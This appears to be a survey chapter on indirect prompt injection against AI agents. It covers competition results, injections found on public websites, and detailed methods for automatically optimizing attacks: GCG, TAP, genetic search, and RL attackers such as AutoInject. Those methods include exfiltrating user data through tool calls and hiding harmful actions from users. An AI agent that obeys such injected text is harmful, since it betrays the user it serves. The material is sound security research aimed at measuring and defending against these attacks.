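*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 13 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about the models that have replaced them.

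Each scenario began in the middle of a conversation, just before the agent read something the attacker partly controlled. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker writes the body of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent made the harmful tool call, which a program checked, and gave no sign of it in its final reply, which a language model judged. Hiding the action from the user in this way depends on the injection's wording, unlike hiding the injection itself in white text on a white background.

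Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Contestants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. These rates are lower than the rates of hijacking because a successful attack also had to hide the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also hid it well enough to count. Opus and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts.

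Attacks succeeded more often on agents with ordinary tools (4.82% of the time) than on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.13%) or on coding agents (2.51%). The organisers suggest that their coding scenarios, which they took from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see how well they transferred. The few that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that work on weak models are therefore a poor test for a strong one.

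Success rates from such contests depend heavily on what the organisers count. Participants in the Arena could try an attack as often as they liked and submit only the promising results for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the submissions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7%. For prohibited actions the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of attempts, but the paper's overall average is 12.7%, so the averages must use a different denominator or weighting. The change from 27.1% to 3.2% therefore doesn't show progress in defence, especially as the contests also defined success differently. In the one that *The Attacker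 Moves Second* (2025) describes, an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's own task.

The Arena's organisers call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But contestants had only one turn per attempt, whereas a real attacker may be able to adapt to what the agent does. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to find.

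### Injections on public websites

Three studies from 2026 looked for injections that people had published on the web for their own purposes. Unit 42 published its catalogue in March. In April, Google (2026) reported the results of scanning several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites.

| | Material searched | How cases were confirmed | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | Phrase search, then classification by Google's Gemini model, then human review | No total given |
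| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | No procedure given | No total given; 12 described in detail |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, plus results from two internet-scanning services | Search for 3,963 phrases, then manual checks, except that matches in headers counted automatically | 15,387 |

Prompt injection in web pages is rare by Khodayari and colleagues' own count, though they call it widespread. In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about 8 per million addresses. These pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, about one in 87,000. The raw number of cases is also misleading because one site can repeat the same text on every page. One template, an instruction to write a story on some topic, accounts for 1,463 cases, all on two hosts.

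Many of the authors were not attacking anyone. Site operators themselves had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Across the whole collection, about 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to detect AI bots, for instance by asking any AI reader to include a certain word in its answer. The largest group, with nearly 8,900 cases, tried to make the model produce rubbish. Around 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 sought secrets or system prompts. (A text could count in more than one group.)

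Google found a similar mixture of pranks, notes to help AI tools summarise a page, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of texts aimed at stealing data or deleting files. These looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

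Cases that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether that means a few dozen new pages or many thousands. The 32% figure also compares only two points in time.

Unit 42's account is more alarming, partly because of how it measures severity. It rates each case by what the attacker intended, since it has little information about which techniques work. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as critical, although a current agent with the necessary access seems very unlikely to obey such a bare order. The company also sells products that protect against these attacks.

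Unit 42's best evidence of serious effort is the scam advertisement. The page contained 24 injection attempts, which used many of the 22 techniques in the catalogue to hide, encode and translate the same basic message. The attackers put in much more work than most site owners, but nearly all the variety was meant to get the message past filters and human readers. They also left labels in the page's code that named each method. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working advert-review system.

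When Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they found on the web, the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so most often, in 4.2% of runs, and in up to 8% when they received plain text. Commercial closed models did so in 0.6%. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools, so these rates don't measure how often agents are hijacked. Still, in Ye and colleagues' experiment, changing the framing alone raised the success rate by far more than 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that few people who write injections on the web have tested them against a model and revised them.

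Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, think that text templates shared across several domains suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases, but they say their data do not show coordination.

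Repeated prompts can have innocent causes. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly the same number of hosts sent an X-LLM header, so a single operator or piece of server software may be responsible for nearly all the copies. People also copy prompts they have seen elsewhere.

Injections can stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked year-old archived copies of the pages with injections they had found in October 2025, and detected an injection in 66% of those copies. Because they started from pages that still had injections, they missed any removed before October. About a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026.

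### What a search for known phrases misses

Google and Khodayari et al. both started by searching for familiar wording, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. This produces many false alarms because articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. More than half of the candidates that Khodayari et al. found in Common Crawl were harmless. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat it as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses.

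A bigger problem is that the search phrases shape the findings. A search built largely around phrases for replacing the model's task will mostly find texts that try to replace it. This weakens Khodayari and colleagues' conclusion that people who write injections rarely use subtle persuasion, which rests on their finding that 99% of the injections they collected try to replace the task directly. A page that presents a harmful step as an ordinary part of installing some software may contain none of the 3,963 phrases. A search for "ignore previous instructions" would also miss a text that claims to come from the user, which was the most effective way of raising Userness in Ye and colleagues' tests. Google's impression of low sophistication has the same weakness, since crude and well-known wordings are the easiest to search for.

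Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss injections that are implicit, disguised, new, written in languages other than English or shown only in images. An archive of page source can also miss text that a script assembles after the page has loaded, such as the text Unit 42 found in the scam advertisement. And a site can send a clean page to ordinary crawlers and an injected one to visitors it recognises as AI agents.

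The archive also leaves out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers. It doesn't include private email, shared documents or calendars, which hold much of what an office agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. None of the three studies gives a lower bound for injections in private messages.

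## Token-by-token search guided by gradients

A program can test far more versions of an attack prompt than a person can, but it can't test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of 20 tokens. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years.

Search programs therefore start from one string and improve it one token at a time. About a million strings differ from a given 20-token string in exactly one place, because each of the 20 tokens could become any of the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary. Testing a million strings for each improvement is still too slow, since every test requires running the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to pick out a few hundred strings that look promising.

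The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as a way to jailbreak chat models. The gradient-guided search in the calendar example belongs to the same family.

### How GCG chooses a swap

The search needs a target sentence and some starting text, often a row of exclamation marks. For a jailbreak, the target is the opening of a compliant reply that repeats the user's request. Zou and colleagues thought that using only "Sure" as the target was too risky, because the search could reach it by finding an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless.

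Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but tokens are discrete and can't change slightly. GCG handles this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The loss is therefore a smooth function of all 50,000 entries in the vector, including the zeros, and one backward pass through the network gives its slope for each of them.

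Replacing token a with token b moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If g(a) and g(b) are the slopes for those entries, and the loss behaved like a straight line between the two tokens, the effect of the swap would be:

change in loss ≈ g(b) − g(a)

The value of g(a) is the same for every replacement at that position, so the program can rank replacements by g(b) alone. One step of the search then goes as follows.

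1. Compute the gradient for every position in the attack text.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from these lists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 new strings and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again.

The program uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by their true loss. In an invented example, the current loss is 2.30, which corresponds to a 10% chance of the target sentence, and the program has drawn four swaps.

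| Swap | Change predicted by the gradient | True loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3, token A | −0.90 | 2.55 |
| Position 1, token B | −0.60 | 2.10 |
| Position 3, token C | −0.40 | 1.61 |
| Position 2, token D | −0.35 | 2.28 |

Token A looked best but would have made the target less likely. The program keeps token C, which doubles the chance of the target to 20%. The published algorithm keeps the best sampled string even when every sample is worse than the current string, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

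Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on 20 tokens, testing 512 strings per step. This took 256,000 tests and 500 gradient computations. Testing every possible single-token swap at every step would take about 500 million tests, nearly 2,000 times as many. With one swap per step, each position changes 25 times on average, so the search can replace all of the starting text.

A universal text takes more computation to find because the program has to test each string on several cases. With the 25 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues used for training, 500 steps could take up to 6.4 million runs of the model. They added the requests one at a time, each only after the text worked on the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all 25, and it also reduces the number of runs.

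### Where the method came from

This way of estimating a swap's effect is older than chatbots. *HotFlip* (2017) used it against classifiers that read text character by character, where changing a single character could cause a wrong label. *OutFlip* (2021) restates the formula for words. It represents a swap as a vector with −1 for the old word and 1 for the new one, and the estimate is the slope of the loss in that direction. HotFlip looked for the swap that would most raise the loss on the correct answer, whereas GCG looks for swaps that lower the loss on a wrong one.

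*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) moved from changing a single input to finding short phrases that work on any input from a dataset. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, these triggers reduced a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. *AutoPrompt* (2020) built on this work to find prompts that bring out what a language model already knows, rather than to attack it.

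AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacement tokens only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 tests per step and measured how often each made a model output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens in length. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Two other gradient methods failed on every string.

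AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at the easier task of getting any compliant answer from Vicuna. GCG did much better only on harder targets, such as exact strings or the more resistant Llama 2. Of these tests, producing an exact string is the closest to making a tool call, which must have exact syntax, including the brackets. But the attack text was the whole user message in that test, so the model had no competing user task.

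### From jailbreaks to injections

Someone writing a jailbreak knows the request and types it in, whereas an injection usually has to be universal, meaning that it works across many different requests. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use some form of automated search, and 6 of those use gradients. Three projects show how gradient-guided search had to change to produce injections. All three attacked models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date.

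In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) divided the injection into a payload and a trigger. The payload is the attacker's instruction in ordinary language, and the trigger is text placed before and after it to make the model treat it as an instruction instead of as data. They searched only for the trigger, so an attacker could reuse it with a new payload without searching again. Their target output was what the model would have written if it had received the payload alone.

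To make the trigger universal, Pasquini and colleagues trained it on prompts drawn from about a million combinations and payloads drawn from about 50,000 instructions. They also placed the injection at random points in ordinary passages. Applications that retrieve documents often split them at line breaks, so they kept line breaks out of the trigger. The search ran for 150 to 250 steps and changed several tokens at once in the early steps.

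On four open models, the triggers beat hand-written ones by 200% to 500%, and on models such as Llama 3 they worked about 95% of the time. An attack counted as a success if the model carried out the payload in its written answer, even if no agent called a tool. Pasquini and colleagues also learned from the search that formatting tags from chat templates, and pieces of program code such as brackets and comment marks, made good triggers. The people who wrote the scam advertisement by hand had used a similar trick when they closed the JSON record.

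In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted one text that would make a model give the attacker's chosen reply across seven kinds of user task, such as spam detection and summarising. They set three types of goal. For a static goal, the model gives the same reply whatever the user asked. For a semi-dynamic goal, it produces the attacker's content and then answers the user. For a dynamic goal, it works the attacker's content into its answer to the user.

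They found that plain GCG converged poorly when the training cases differed from one another, so they used momentum. This standard technique adds the previous step's gradient to the current one, which keeps the search from changing direction too sharply. They ran the search for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each, again 256,000 in total, but each candidate had to work on five training examples and the text was 150 tokens long.

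| Goal | Plain GCG | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 79% | 81% |
| Semi-dynamic | 14% | 35% |
| Dynamic | 29% | 34% |

Momentum helped mainly with the semi-dynamic goal. The static rate of 81% is an average over tasks, and "universal" slightly overstates how consistently the attack worked across them. It succeeded 96% of the time when the user wanted hate speech detected but only 36% when the user wanted a summary.

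All the hand-written prompts in the comparison scored zero on every task, although hand-written prompts have succeeded in other tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the injected tasks, which were harmless in earlier tests but asked for malicious output in theirs. The model, Llama-2-7b-chat, is trained to refuse such requests, so the injection may have had to overcome those refusals as well as the user's instructions. If so, the test partly measured jailbreaking, and its results are a poor guide to injections that ask for an ordinary action such as sending an email.

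In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues tried to produce a tool call, which neither of the projects above attempted. They wanted an agent to pick out words or personal details from the user's conversation and send them to the attacker as part of a web address. The address depends on the conversation, so no single string could serve as the target. They instead optimized the attack prompt on 100 real conversations, each paired with the tool call they wanted, and gave extra weight in the loss to the characters that open the call.

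The search almost never converged when it started from meaningless text. Fu and colleagues instead started with a readable description of what they wanted and used the search to obscure it. They tested the resulting prompts on 100 other conversations. The table compares the search with a hand-written request for the same thing. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and ordinary prose scored below 10 on the model they used.

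| Model and prompt | Correctly formed call | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, hand-written | 86% | 260 |
| Mistral Nemo, found by search | 90% | 5,413 |
| GLM-4, hand-written | 32.3% | 281 |
| GLM-4, found by search | 92.4% | 39,211 |

On GLM-4 the search nearly tripled the rate. On Mistral Nemo, 27 hours of searching raised the share of correctly formed calls by only four percentage points, but the calls carried better information, with a GPT-based score for the extracted words rising from 38.3% to 83.7%. The prompt's obscurity can also help somewhat when an attack depends on people not understanding the text. In Fu and colleagues' main scenario, a job applicant copies the prompt from a prompt-sharing site, believing it will improve a cover letter.

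This form of delivery also makes the attack easier, because the text reaches the model as the user's latest message, with no other request beside it. Text in a calendar entry instead arrives as a tool result in the middle of a task. This difference may partly explain why Fu and colleagues could aim at the exact call, while Hofer and colleagues got better results on Qwen3-4B by aiming at a statement of agreement. The readable starting text probably helped too.

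### How much the gradients help

The straight-line estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The loss can bend in any direction between the old token and the new one, as it did for token A in the example. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a more specific fault. The estimate multiplies how well a swap's direction agrees with the gradient by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. A distant token can therefore outrank a close one that lies in a better direction, even though the estimate is least reliable for distant tokens. *TAO-Attack* addresses this by ranking candidates by direction first.

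*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, tested whether the gradient ranking predicts which token swaps will help. Within shortlists of 1,024 tokens per position, successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. When the program chose candidates without gradients, the tokens that the gradient ranked highest accounted for more than their share of improvements, but many improvements came from tokens it did not rank highly.

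The two findings are compatible. The gradient seems much better at separating a promising group of tokens from the rest of the vocabulary than at ranking the tokens within that group. GCG needs little more than this separation, because it samples at random from the shortlist and chooses among the samples by their true loss. The task in *ADAPT* was not an attack, so the pattern may differ for injections.

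If a rough shortlist of candidates is enough, a method that takes less computation than a backward pass might be able to produce it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient from the backward pass with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. With Zou and colleagues' settings, this could save only a little computation, because each step runs one backward pass and tests 512 candidates. The saving would matter more in a search with few candidates.

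*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses no gradients. Its program tries random tokens at each position in turn and keeps the best one only if it lowers the loss. The method is deliberately crude, so if it succeeds, the harmful behaviour was easy to reach. It would also make a good control for GCG. Running both on the same injections with the same number of tests would show how much the gradients contribute, which papers that compare GCG only with hand-written prompts do not show.

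Most other recent variants still use gradients. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), they change the target sentence, the starting text or the position of the tokens, or train a second model to generate new attack texts from earlier successes. *Breadth Beats Depth* proposes running several short searches and continuing the promising ones, instead of running a single long search, so that less computation goes to runs that start badly.

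Two of the variants concern where the searched tokens go. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) studies placing them before the request as well as after it. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserts probe tokens in every gap in the prompt and uses them to decide where the attack tokens should go. In an indirect injection, the attacker can place tokens around their own injected instruction, as Pasquini and colleagues did, but not inside the user's request. All of these variants are jailbreaking methods, so their gains may not carry over to agents.

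### What can go wrong between the search and the agent

GCG searches over tokens, but the attacker delivers text, which the agent's software may split into different tokens. For example, a search might put the tokens "inter" and "net" side by side, and the software might then encode that text as the single token "internet". The computed loss would then be for a token sequence the agent never receives. As *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes, GCG guards against this by converting candidates to text and back to tokens, and discarding those whose tokens change, unless this happens to all of them.

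The check cannot cover neighbouring text that the attacker doesn't know. In an email or a web page, the first and last characters of an injection may merge into tokens with the text next to them. A different split at the edges is more likely to break a string that a program has tuned token by token than a sentence written by a person, which would probably still work.

The output also looks like noise, with fragments of words, stray punctuation and often several alphabets. A person who finds it in a calendar entry may not know what it does, but will see that it doesn't belong there. Software can detect it too, and Liu and colleagues concede that their attack is weak against filters that measure perplexity. An attacker can add a penalty for unnatural text to the loss, but the search then has to find tokens that both make the attack work and read naturally.

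GCG needs white-box access, so an attacker cannot run it directly on most commercial models. Fu and colleagues searched on the open model Mistral Nemo, then tried the resulting prompt on LeChat, Mistral's commercial assistant, assuming that it ran on a similar model. The prompt worked there too. If no similar open model exists, an attacker has to hope that a prompt found on a less similar one will transfer, or search using only the target's replies.

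## Search with a language model as the attacker

An attacker who can see only a target's replies cannot use gradients to choose which words to change. The attacker can instead give a failed prompt to a language model, which suggests why it failed and writes another. The resulting prompts are usually readable sentences.

### Propose, run, score, revise

Most searches of this kind repeat the same four steps.

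1. An attacker model writes a candidate text, given the target action and often some earlier attempts.
2. The program puts the text where the agent will read it and runs the agent.
3. A fixed check or a judge model scores the result.
4. The program uses the score to change either what the attacker model reads next or the attacker model's weights.

*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for agents and adds a library of strategies, which starts empty. The program picks a sensitive tool at random, looks up a strategy that suits it and has the attacker model write an injection. The program saves the strategy if the agent calls the tool. Otherwise, another model reads the agent's reasoning to find out why the attack failed, and the program revises the strategy and tries again, up to a fixed limit. Many of the saved strategies were too specific to reuse, so the program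 also merges similar ones, provided the success rate doesn't fall by more than a set amount. On a group of open models, the attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a baseline. Outsiders can seldom read an agent's reasoning, though, so they would have to build the library on a model that shows it.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), an AI agent ran the whole search, proposing, testing, diagnosing and revising prompts. The researchers monitored the agent and redirected it when it stalled.

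### One line, a tree or a population

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), originally a jailbreaking method, makes a single sequence of attempts. The attacker model reads its last prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, then writes a revised prompt and repeats the process. This takes few queries, but if the sequence starts from a poor idea, the attacker may use all its attempts refining that idea. An attacker can run several sequences in parallel, but it doesn't use the results of one to improve the others.

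Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several revisions of each attempt instead of one. Before running the agent, it discards texts that are no longer aimed at the target action. After the runs, it keeps only the highest-scoring texts and writes several new revisions of each. A version of TAP wrote the fluent administrator's order in the calendar example.

Here is a small tree for that example, with invented scores from 1 to 10. The program starts from one text, writes three revisions of every text it keeps, and keeps two texts after the first round.

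| Round | Text | What the agent does | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Answers the user and ignores the injection | 1 | Drop |
| 1 | B | Asks the user whether to send the email | 5 | Keep |
| 1 | C | Starts a draft but doesn't send it | 4 | Keep |
| 2 | B1 | Ignores the injection | 1 | Drop |
| 2 | B2 | Asks the user again | 5 | Drop |
| 2 | B3 | No run: the text no longer asks for an email | None | Drop |
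| 2 | C1 | Sends the email to the wrong address | 7 | Drop |
| 2 | C2 | Sends the right email to the right address | 10 | Success |
| 2 | C3 | Starts a draft again | 4 | Drop |

The program wrote nine revisions and ran the agent on eight of them. The text that worked came from C, which was second best in the first round. A search that kept just the top text would have dropped C and spent the second round on B, whose revisions didn't produce a working attack. Keeping more texts protects against this but takes more runs.

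The judge's errors also matter more here than in a one-off test, because they steer the search. Hofer and colleagues' judge often counted an agent's promise to act as a success. Such a judge may keep the branches in which the agent promises most and drop those in which it has begun to act. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a judge to choose which texts to develop but relied on AgentDojo's fixed checks to decide whether an attack had worked.

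Genetic search keeps a population of texts and changes them over generations. He and colleagues used a version based on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into a grid by type and keeps the best one in each cell. A weak text of an unusual type can therefore outlast a stronger text of a common type. The attacker model creates each new candidate by rewriting one text from the population, drawing on others for ideas. Unlike TAP, the search does not prune early.

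Both searches ran on 40 of AgentDojo's pairs of user and injection tasks. TAP had up to 250 attempts per pair, and genetic search had up to 248.

| Model without added defences | Hijacked by TAP | Hijacked by genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Genetic search did better on all three models with almost the same budget. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, and its refusals had been removed because models with safety training often decline to write injections. The percentages don't estimate how vulnerable these models are across AgentDojo, since the researchers chose pairs on which simpler attacks had already hijacked another model, Qwen3-4B.

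Both searches start from nothing on every new task. Applying both to 420 task pairs could take as many as 209,160 runs of a single agent. This is a serious obstacle for developers, who often want thousands of working attacks for training a model to resist them.

### When nearly every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning spreads the cost by training the attacker model itself, so that what it learns on one task can help on the next. The methods in this section use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It has the attacker model write a group of texts for the same task, runs the agent on each and compares each text's reward with the rest of the group:

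advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely.

The simplest reward is 1 if the agent carries out the target action and 0 if it doesn't. If one text in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125, so the successful text has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38, which is a clear signal. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from eight runs of the agent. When one text in a thousand works, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success.

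The reward also doesn't measure how close an attempt came to succeeding. An email sent to the wrong address scores 0, and so does an injection that the agent never noticed.

The attacker model may also stop exploring. *PISmith* (2026) used plain GRPO to train an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model specially trained to resist injection. The average reward stayed near zero, and the attacker's word choices became so uniform that it effectively stopped exploring. The paper's proposed method, also called PISmith, adds a bonus for varied word choice and changes how much weight different advantages receive.

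RL-Hammer (2025) trains the attacker on an undefended model and a defended one together, because attacks on the defended model rarely succeed at first. The attacker can learn from its more frequent successes against the undefended model while the defended model still resists every attack. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) object that the attacker would have to run the undefended model in the target's own environment, which an outsider usually can't do, though a developer testing its own agent easily can.

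### AutoInject

Chen and colleagues proposed a different solution, AutoInject, which gives partial credit for failed attempts. The attacker, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the program adds to a fixed hand-written template. The template already impersonates the user and promises that the agent can return to the original task afterwards, so the attacker only has to improve an existing injection.

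The program keeps the best suffix so far as a reference. For each new suffix, it asks a feedback model, usually GPT-4o mini, which of the two is more likely to get both the attacker's task and the user's task done. The feedback model reasons in writing and ends with a 1 if it favours the new suffix or a 0 if it doesn't. The program reads off the probability that the model gave to the 1 and uses it as a comparison score. The total reward is:

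R = 0.7 × (attacker's task done) + 0.3 × (user's task done) + γ × (comparison score)

The weight γ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the attempts, then falls to 0.5 and 0.3, and is 0.1 for the second half. Suppose two suffixes tried early on both fail to hijack the agent, which finishes the user's task each time. If their comparison scores are 0.6 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.78 and 0.54. GRPO can use this difference in training, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases.

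The weakness is that the extra signal is only another model's guess, and at first these weights can score a failed attack above a successful one. A failed suffix with a perfect comparison score and a finished user task gets 1.1, while a suffix that hijacks the agent but spoils the user's task gets 0.94 if its comparison score is 0.3. The falling weight on the comparison score limits this problem, since by the second half of the budget the failed suffix would get only 0.4.

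Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on nine models, with a budget of 260 attempts per task pair. The table covers the six commercial models. "Random mutation" is a search that uses the same reward and budget but doesn't train an attacker model. It replaces 30% of the best suffix at random and keeps the change if the score rises.

| Target model | Best template | Random mutation | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
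| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.96% against less than 35% for templates. Its results section and appendix both give 58.00%, against 23.60% for the best template, so the lower figures are safer to cite.

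The comparison with templates favors AutoInject, because each template was a fixed text while AutoInject could revise its suffix up to 260 times. Random mutation is the better control because it had the same number of attempts. AutoInject beat it by 24 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 3 to 7 points on the other five models. The 24-point gap should be treated with some caution, since the random-mutation figure is the same for both Gemini models (34.04%), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In the abstract for the ICML conference, Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject's improvements over the other attacks are statistically significant.

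On the banking tasks, they also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-4.1 nano, an untrained attacker model with enough attempts did nearly as well as a trained one. Against GPT-5 nano, the full method succeeded about twice as often as the stripped-down version. This is consistent with partial credit helping most when real successes are rare.

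AutoInject's result on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of the model that stalled plain GRPO, has attracted attention because the model's training is meant to stop injections. The test had only 32 task pairs, and AutoInject succeeded on 7 of them (21.88%). Five of the six templates never succeeded and the sixth succeeded once, so the paper's statement that templates "fail completely" is slightly too strong. Chen and colleagues chose the pairs they considered hardest, so the rate might be higher on easier ones. They don't report a random-mutation result for this model, so it is unclear how much of AutoInject's advantage over the templates comes from the learned attacker and how much from having more attempts.

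AutoInject also seemed to make some agents better at the user's task. GPT-5 nano completed 80.4% of user tasks without an attack and 90.2% with one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which includes the user's task. Their way of counting probably explains part of the gain, because it gives the attacked agent extra chances that the agent without an attack doesn't get. A pair counts as a full success for the user if any successful attack on it also left the user's task finished. If no attack worked, the agent only has to complete the user's task in one of the attempts.

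The suffixes look like GCG's output, partly because the designers included examples of such nonsense strings in the attacker model's instructions. One suffix, which repeats a word from church liturgy, hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70 of 949 task pairs and GPT-5 nano on 2.

AutoInject doesn't need access to the target's weights, but it must run the target many times and learn after each run whether both tasks succeeded, which someone planting text in a stranger's inbox can't do. The results also leave out models that ask before they act, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept requesting clarification that AgentDojo can't provide. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to ask for confirmation may be a good defence.

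### Many attacks, few strategies

Developers run these searches on their own models mainly to collect attacks for retraining, so the search that finds the most attacks seems preferable. He and colleagues tested this by running RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B for 250 training steps each, on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and hijacked the agent at least once on 69% of the pairs, compared with 4,282 attacks and 33% of the pairs for RL-Hammer.

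They then retrained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested both copies on the 40 AgentDojo pairs with attacks that weren't used in the retraining: TAP, genetic search and ChatInject, a set of prewritten injections that imitate chat templates. The copy retrained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful attack against it worked on 19 of the 40 pairs, compared with 11 for the copy retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

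He and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to act on an injected input as it did on the clean version. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful attack hijacked and includes a third collection from PIPETTE, their own method.

| Retrained model | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
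| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

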